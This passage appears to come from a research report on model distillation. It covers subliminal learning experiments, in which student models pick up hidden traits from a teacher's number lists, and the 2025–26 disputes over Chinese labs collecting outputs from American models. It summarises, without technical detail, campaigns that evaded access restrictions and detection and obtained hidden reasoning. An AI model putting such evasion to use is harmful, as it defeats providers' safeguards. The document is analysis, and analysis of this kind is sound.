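The rank $r$ is the number of columns of $B$ and of rows of $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The wolf preference was strongest at a rank of 32 and fell to 10.3 per cent at 512. For the animals tested, the preference disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

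Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Qwen's default system prompt names the model and its maker. When Nief and colleagues trained the rank-32 student with this prompt and tested it without one, it mentioned wolves only 12.9 per cent of the time. They concluded that subliminal learning is fragile.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect as the student learning a steering vector, a fixed direction that pushes its activations towards the trait. It also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later produced the effect in Pythia-160M while training all its weights with plain gradient descent, so low-rank training isn't necessary, at least in a small model, although it seems to help in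 larger ones.

### Why the same starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for a student and teacher that start from the same weights. Suppose a small change $\Delta_T$ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. Let $G$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $G\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small gradient step, with step size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

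$$\Delta_S=\eta\,G^{\top}G\,\Delta_T$$

The inner product of the two changes is

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\|G\Delta_T\|^2\ge0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's change was itself a gradient step that strengthened the trait, a small enough step by the student can't weaken it to a first approximation.

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. The first weight is the strength of its preference for wolves, and its output on number prompts is $w_1+2w_2$. The teacher's first weight rises to 0.1, so its output also rises to 0.1. One training step on this output, with a step size of 0.2, moves the student to (0.02, 0.04). The student now matches the teacher's output on number prompts exactly and has also acquired a fifth of its preference for wolves. In a model with a different start, the output might respond as $-w_1+2w_2$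 instead. The same training would then move it to (−0.02, 0.04), which would weaken its preference for wolves.

The theorem covers one small step on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the experiments use many steps on sampled numbers. It also doesn't rule out a trait passing between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that such transfer should fail because the two models would connect numbers and preferences differently. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects. Answers on many subjects may contain real hints about the trait, which any student could learn.

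Tang and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities using Pythia and OLMo, two families of small models for which researchers can vary the starting weights and the pretraining data. They had to retrain some of the models because several published ones that supposedly had different starting weights actually had the same ones. The table shows the share of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student, with the median gain among those students in brackets, in percentage points.

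| Teacher and student | Pythia-160M | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% (35.3) | 86% (9.6) |
| Same starting weights, different data or data order | 47% (6.0) | 37% (2.1) |
| Different starting weights, same data and order (Pythia) or same data source (OLMo) | 16% (1.9) | 48% (3.4) |
| Both different | 19% (0.8) | 37% (2.5) |

Transfer was possible in every row, so a shared starting point isn't necessary. It clearly helped in Pythia, but in OLMo, models that shared only their starting weights did no better than models that shared nothing. Starting from the same fully pretrained model, as in the original experiments, helped in both families.

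The pattern changed when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 a teacher from another model had more influence than one made from the student's own base. Much of this may be direct copying. The training text contained no animals, but the teacher gave animal names a higher probability than usual, and the student could copy that. In another test, with two sizes of Pythia, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training objective, and almost none of the preference passed from the smaller model to the larger.

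The frequency of each number was sometimes also enough to pass on much of the effect. When Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher had used it, Pythia students kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect, while OLMo students kept only 5 to 36 per cent. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect, so the signal there probably lay in their order or their relation to the prompt.

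These results connect a model's weight origin to its behaviour. When two students train on the same answers, the one that already shares the teacher's weights may acquire more of the teacher's traits, including some that nobody meant to pass on. Training a suspect model on the original's number lists would still be a weak test of ancestry, because the effect is unreliable even between identical models and sometimes occurs between unrelated ones. Comparing the weights directly would be far better evidence.

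### Gaps that come from the base model

A student that falls short of its teacher may have started from too weak a model. The simplest way to test this is to train different students on the same teacher's text. Gudibande and colleagues did this and found that larger base models brought steady gains, while more imitation data did not. The R1 students show the same pattern, with AIME scores rising from 28.9 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 72.6 per cent for the largest. Size was not the only factor, since the Llama student with 70 billion weights scored 70.0 per cent, slightly below the Qwen student with 32 billion.

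Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compared different teachers for the same student. They first improved small models by reinforcement learning, then used the improved versions to teach fresh copies of the originals. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text was enough for the students to match their teachers on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. In one of the tests, they also trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on text from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves more than 95 per cent of the problems, but this student fell well short of its teacher.

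Measured by test scores, a student can copy a teacher completely if the teacher was trained from the student's own base model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the student's network being able to represent the teacher. A separately trained model with the same architecture could also represent the teacher, so this explanation does not require shared weight origin. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp differs from the Llama student in size, architecture and training. Isolating the effect of origin would require repeating the experiment with two equally capable teachers of the same architecture, only one of which was trained from the student's base model.

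The original model's weights are the best starting point for copying its behaviour, but they also leave the clearest evidence of the copy's origin, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the model secretly.

A teacher can also be too large for its student. In *SOD* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion weights did worse with a 14-billion-weight teacher than with a 4-billion-weight one. But when *SOD* gave less weight to the steps on which the teacher's guidance was unreliable, the larger teacher produced the better student. In one set of tests in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), the larger of two teachers produced better or equally good students on four of five tasks.

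### Gaps that come from the prompts

The best evidence on the effect of prompts is still the Natural Questions experiment of 2023. With the same base models and teacher, the larger student scored 12 points higher when trained on targeted questions than when trained on broad conversations. The change in answer format probably accounts for part of the difference.

A copier can also make better use of answers already collected. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, let the student estimate how useful each answer is for the task it wants to learn. The usefulness $v_i$ measures how much a small training step on answer $i$ would improve the student on that task, and the answer then receives a weight of

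$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta v_j}}$$

where $\eta$ controls how selective the student is. With $\eta=1$, two answers with usefulness 0 and 2 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

Allouah and colleagues tried this on teachers whose outputs had been altered to make them less useful for training. On two sets of mathematics problems, selective students scored roughly 50 per cent higher than students that treated all answers equally. This mostly shows that researchers had overrated such defences by testing them against weak copying methods. A student's poor score also isn't good evidence that the teacher's answers lacked the necessary information.

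### Gaps that come from hidden reasoning

R1's students could read its reasoning in full, but many companies now hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured what this costs a student. It trained Qwen3.5-9B on records of Google's Gemini 3 Pro carrying out tasks on websites, and varied only how much of the written reasoning the records included:

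| Reasoning in the training records | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Each passage cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Each passage cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |

Removing the reasoning from the training data led the student to complete about a fifth fewer tasks. Truncating the reasoning reduced its success even more, probably because the student learned to stop mid-thought. Letting the teacher think for longer also produced a worse student, with a success rate of 24.4 per cent, because the teacher's visible reasoning did not get longer. This is fairly direct evidence that hiding a model's reasoning protects it from copying to some extent, but a student trained only on the actions still completed a third of the tasks.

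Summaries of the reasoning restore some of the lost information. Allouah and colleagues found that students learned a useful amount from the summaries that commercial models provide. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) trained agents on a teacher's actions together with summaries of the reasoning behind them. One agent, built on Qwen3-32B, solved 21.7 per cent of a set of software tasks, but only 5.1 per cent when it had to act without reasoning first. Before this training, the model's score dropped little under the same restriction, so the agent's improvement depended on having learned to reason.

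A control experiment with a smaller student tested whether the content of the summaries matters. A student trained on actions paired with summaries of other steps solved 3.7 per cent of the software tasks, compared with 5.5 per cent for one trained only on actions. On a second set of tasks, the mismatched summaries seemed to help a little (23.0 against 17.9 per cent), though the uncertainty ranges just touch.

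### Gaps that come from a lack of practice

A student that trains only on its teacher's text never sees what to do after a mistake of its own. Suppose it has a probability $\varepsilon$ of departing from the teacher at each step, and once it has done so, every later step goes wrong. In an answer of $L$ steps, it has departed by step $l$ with a probability of at most $l\varepsilon$. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

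$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}l\varepsilon=\frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this comes to 0.055 wrong steps in a ten-step answer and 5.05 in a 100-step answer. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain why students drift away from their teachers. It applies the quadratic rate to the difference between the two models' distributions of whole answers, but that difference can grow no faster than $L\varepsilon$. The quadratic rate applies to the number of wrong steps, and only in the worst case, where the student never recovers.

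The usual remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probability for each token. If the main problem were lack of practice on the student's own answers, this should beat fine-tuning on the teacher's text. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods using teachers derived from the student's own base model and found no benefit in accuracy or speed. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) similarly found that well-tuned training on text from several teachers could match training on the student's own answers.

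Practice may matter more when the student can't represent its teacher. Zhang and colleagues prove that training on the teacher's text can then fail even for one-step answers, where errors can't accumulate, because the teacher may rarely give the kind of answer the student can learn. A small student might need a simple solution to a problem that its teacher nearly always solves in a more sophisticated way. If the student tries the simple solution itself, the teacher can still give it a good score. A failure that seems to come from a lack of practice may therefore really come from a weaker base model.

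An outsider can't get the teacher's probabilities for the student's attempts, but other feedback can substitute for them. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how to derive this feedback from the teacher's written answers to the same prompts. SODA describes another method, which trains a second model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's and rewards the student for answers that look like the teacher's.

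## Distillation disputes between AI companies in 2025 and 2026

In a distillation dispute, the owner of the supposed teacher model can see who queried it, but only the developer of the supposed student model knows what happened to the answers.

The best-known dispute began in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but gave no details. Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also accused DeepSeek. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

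### Evidence from account and traffic logs

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and Claude's response. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic added Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the companies it accused.

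| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

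Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one exchange per account every 100 seconds around the clock. No individual uses a chatbot like this, but a reseller with many ordinary customers might produce similar traffic. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese users often go through resellers. The accusations therefore depend on how well Anthropic can tell who was behind an account.

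Anthropic's evidence is fairly specific. The company says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests the accounts were not unconnected customers.

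The counts are less informative than they look because many of the exchanges were not training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its software for developing models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges but may not have saved them all. Companies also share resellers, and some of the accounts in one pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

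The logs can also miss outputs that a company obtained indirectly. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so counting its own requests would not show how many of Claude's answers it had.

Even an accurate count of training examples would be a poor measure of their effect. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train the R1 students, but S1 made large gains in mathematics with only 1,000. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report could therefore have mattered a great deal, while Alibaba's 151 million could have added little to its models' existing abilities. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It gives no details of those experiments, and they could not establish how much such data improved Qwen or Kimi.

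In some cases the logs may show training as well as the collection of answers. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could presumably see that training took place. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It doesn't explain how it knows this, but Alibaba also used Claude for development work, which might have revealed it.

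OpenAI published a similar report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. It describes attempts since early July to obtain the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, counts 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts, far below Anthropic's figures. But hidden reasoning is probably more useful per example than ordinary answers, as the experiment with web agents suggests. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, although Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, outside researchers had reported in August that Moonshot might have found a way to obtain such reasoning, and their work also implicated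 Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

Outsiders can't check any of these logs. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. An independent auditor with access to the account records could at least check who sent the requests. Still, Anthropic's claims are detailed and cover several separate campaigns, so Claude's answers very probably were collected on a large scale.

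### Accusations by US officials

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a diplomatic cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

Kratsios made a more precise accusation on 22 July, about a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 and had built an internal platform to switch between methods of access and avoid detection. He did not include that information in the post. Days earlier, the Treasury Secretary had said that the government could impose sanctions if proof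 of copying emerged.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.ai). According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said that the companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

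CyberScoop reports that U.S. agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models for Kimi K2 and K3. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-4o among the sources for K2 and Claude Fable 5 among those for K3. If the accusation is right, looking for a single teacher makes little sense, because a model that learned from 18 others might not closely resemble any of them.

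Anthropic's report, published two days later, only partly supports the claim about Fable. Anthropic says the campaigns it had attributed since February targeted its Opus models, and that most of the requests Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to Opus. The report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. That case may well be Zhipu's, since the report describes how Zhipu tried to use Fable for cybersecurity work and gave up. The government might have had evidence from other sources, or Anthropic might have left something out, but the public evidence on K3 points more clearly to Opus than to Fable.

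The advisory may also not be independent of the companies' reports. Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same logs.

They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, in a passage quoted by Wright (2026) in *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else*. The logs are not enough to support this claim, which also depends on what else went into the models. They also accused DeepSeek of using distilled data to train R1 and concluded that its claim of needing very little computing power was false, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Distillation would not by itself make DeepSeek's figures wrong, but it would mean that they left out the cost of training the teacher model, which someone else had paid.

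### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

The most recent accusation has the weakest public evidence. On 29 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. The accusation appears to concern two newer models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1-Pro. The companies reportedly turned to Astra after Anthropic strengthened its defences.

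IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that the allegations rest largely on anonymous sources and that no public technical evidence confirms them. Tian's finding that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often calls itself ChatGPT is consistent with the allegations, but a model can also learn to do this from web pages.

### What developers have described themselves

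Some of the best evidence of distillation comes from researchers who did it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, having GPT-4o mini translate them, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers wrote that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

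An earlier Reuters review covered more than 80 papers and patents by researchers linked to the Chinese military. The researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train small systems that they could run on their own computers, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*.

These authors had little reason to invent a dependence on American models, so we can be confident that they used them. But their papers describe particular research projects, most with small student models and narrow tasks. Openly distilling GPT-4o into a small model for translation or planning doesn't show that Alibaba trained its best models the same way. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could hold back original work, which suggests they considered it useful but limited.

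### Similar answers, similar ideas and JoyIn

Public evidence from the models' answers mostly concerns style. Kimi K3 writes more like Claude than earlier Kimi models did, though a July claim about Fable 5 suggested the reverse.

If Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some requests to Claude, as Anthropic reported, a researcher who tested their online services at that time may have been studying Claude's answers rather than those of the companies' own models. The same problem affects benchmark scores. Researchers can avoid it by running the published weights on their own computers, because a downloaded model can't pass a question to another company without the user's knowledge.

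The only prominent accusation in the opposite direction came on 10 September, when Guo Renjie, chief executive of the Chinese robotics start-up JoyIn, accused OpenAI of "a direct distillation of us without any modifications". Constantin (2026) explains in *JoyIn accuses OpenAI of copying its ideas and website* that Guo's letter was about technical ideas, the concept of an alien intelligence and the design of a web page, so the accusation does not concern distillation in the usual sense. Guo had presented an "extraterrestrial visitor" framework in Silicon Valley on 16 August, and OpenAI's chief scientist published the essay "An Alien Mind" on 6 September.

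JoyIn also said that its website, with similar particle effects, had gone live at the end of July. That would be about five weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, although Constantin describes the gap as more than two months. JoyIn announced Aether, its model for controlling humanoid robots, only on the day of the letter, a week after Astra's launch. OpenAI could hardly have trained Astra on Aether's answers unless it had earlier access that Guo did not describe.

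This is better described as a complaint about ideas and design, though Wright calls it the first known case of a Chinese developer accusing an American one of distillation. JoyIn said it had started legal proceedings. OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from CNBC, which first reported the letter in English. Neither CNBC nor Constantin's publication could verify the claims.

### The replies

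China's foreign ministry called the accusation in Kratsios's April memo "slander", according to 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*, a summary of press reports. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete.

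They are right that distillation is standard. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models, and the three US agencies also call the technique legitimate. But the American complaint is about permission and deception, which the defence that everyone distils does not address. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic accuses the companies of using false identities and stolen payment details.

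DeepSeek has denied the original accusation. It told the referees of the version of its R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025 that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It accepted that its base model had learned from web pages, which contain text by other companies' models. The US agencies' account of R1 contradicts the denial, and neither side has published the training data that would settle the question. Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond when Reuters asked about their researchers' papers.

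Critics of the American companies also point out that these companies trained their models on other people's writing without asking. This is a reasonable objection to the companies' moral position, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot or Alibaba copied Claude. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that American developers now build products on Chinese open models. This has no bearing on the question either, and those developers use weights that the Chinese companies published for others to use.

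A court could order a developer to hand over its training records, but American companies have preferred to lobby the government. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that this is because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough to sue over it.

### Accused models and their alleged teachers

If a model learned most of its abilities from another, we might expect the two to have similar test scores. In January 2025, DeepSeek published scores for R1 and two OpenAI models that are possible teachers. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

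| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 9.3 |
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 74.6 |
| GPQA | 71.5 | 75.7 | 49.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 | 63.4 | 32.9 |

R1 can't have learned to solve competition problems just by imitating GPT-4o, which failed at more than 90 per cent of them. R1's scores are very close to o1's, as one would expect if it had been successfully distilled from o1. But OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, and DeepSeek describes a method, reinforcement learning, that could have produced the same scores without a teacher model. The scores are therefore consistent with both distillation from o1 and DeepSeek's description.

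There is less evidence about Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE reports that experts say it matches other leading models on several benchmarks and sometimes beats them, but the article gives no scores. Even equal overall scores would be weak evidence of distillation, because developers try to do well on the same benchmarks.

Shared mistakes would be more informative. If two unrelated models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, and its three wrong answers are equally likely, they would pick the same one a third of the time. A much higher rate would suggest a common source, as it did with Llama3-V and the bamboo slips. Some wrong answers are common among all models, though, so an investigator would have to compare the rate with that of several models nobody suspects of copying.

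Another possibility is to use tests that appeared after both models had finished training. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios has questioned how reliable distilled models will be. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view, that the reasoning a student model learns helps it with tasks far from those in the collected answers. If Kratsios is right, accused models should fall further behind their teachers on new kinds of problem. But independent models tuned for popular benchmarks would do the same.

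### How much of the progress came from distillation

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne. These two people probably know better how the models were made, but they also have more reason to play down distillation. All three sources are unnamed, and none gives a figure for how much distillation contributed.

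Measuring the effect of the answers collected from American models would require training the same model twice, with and without them. If a company's new model scores 70 per cent on a test where its last one scored 50, those answers could account for all 20 points or for none. If a control model trained on everything except those answers scored 65, they would account for 5 points. Nobody has published such a control for any of the accused models.

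Even the result of a control could be disputed. A developer without Claude's answers would replace them, perhaps by paying people to write examples or by using its own older model, so the measured effect would depend on how good the replacement was. A control that removed only the answers would also keep any benefit the company got from having Claude write its code or grade its other data.

Future events might provide a rough substitute. If distillation is the main reason for Chinese companies' progress, that progress should slow once American companies manage to keep them from using American models. So far the accused companies have reportedly switched to another teacher model when one became harder to use. In November the United States also announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. If Chinese models now fall behind, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was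 less access to American models' answers or to chips.
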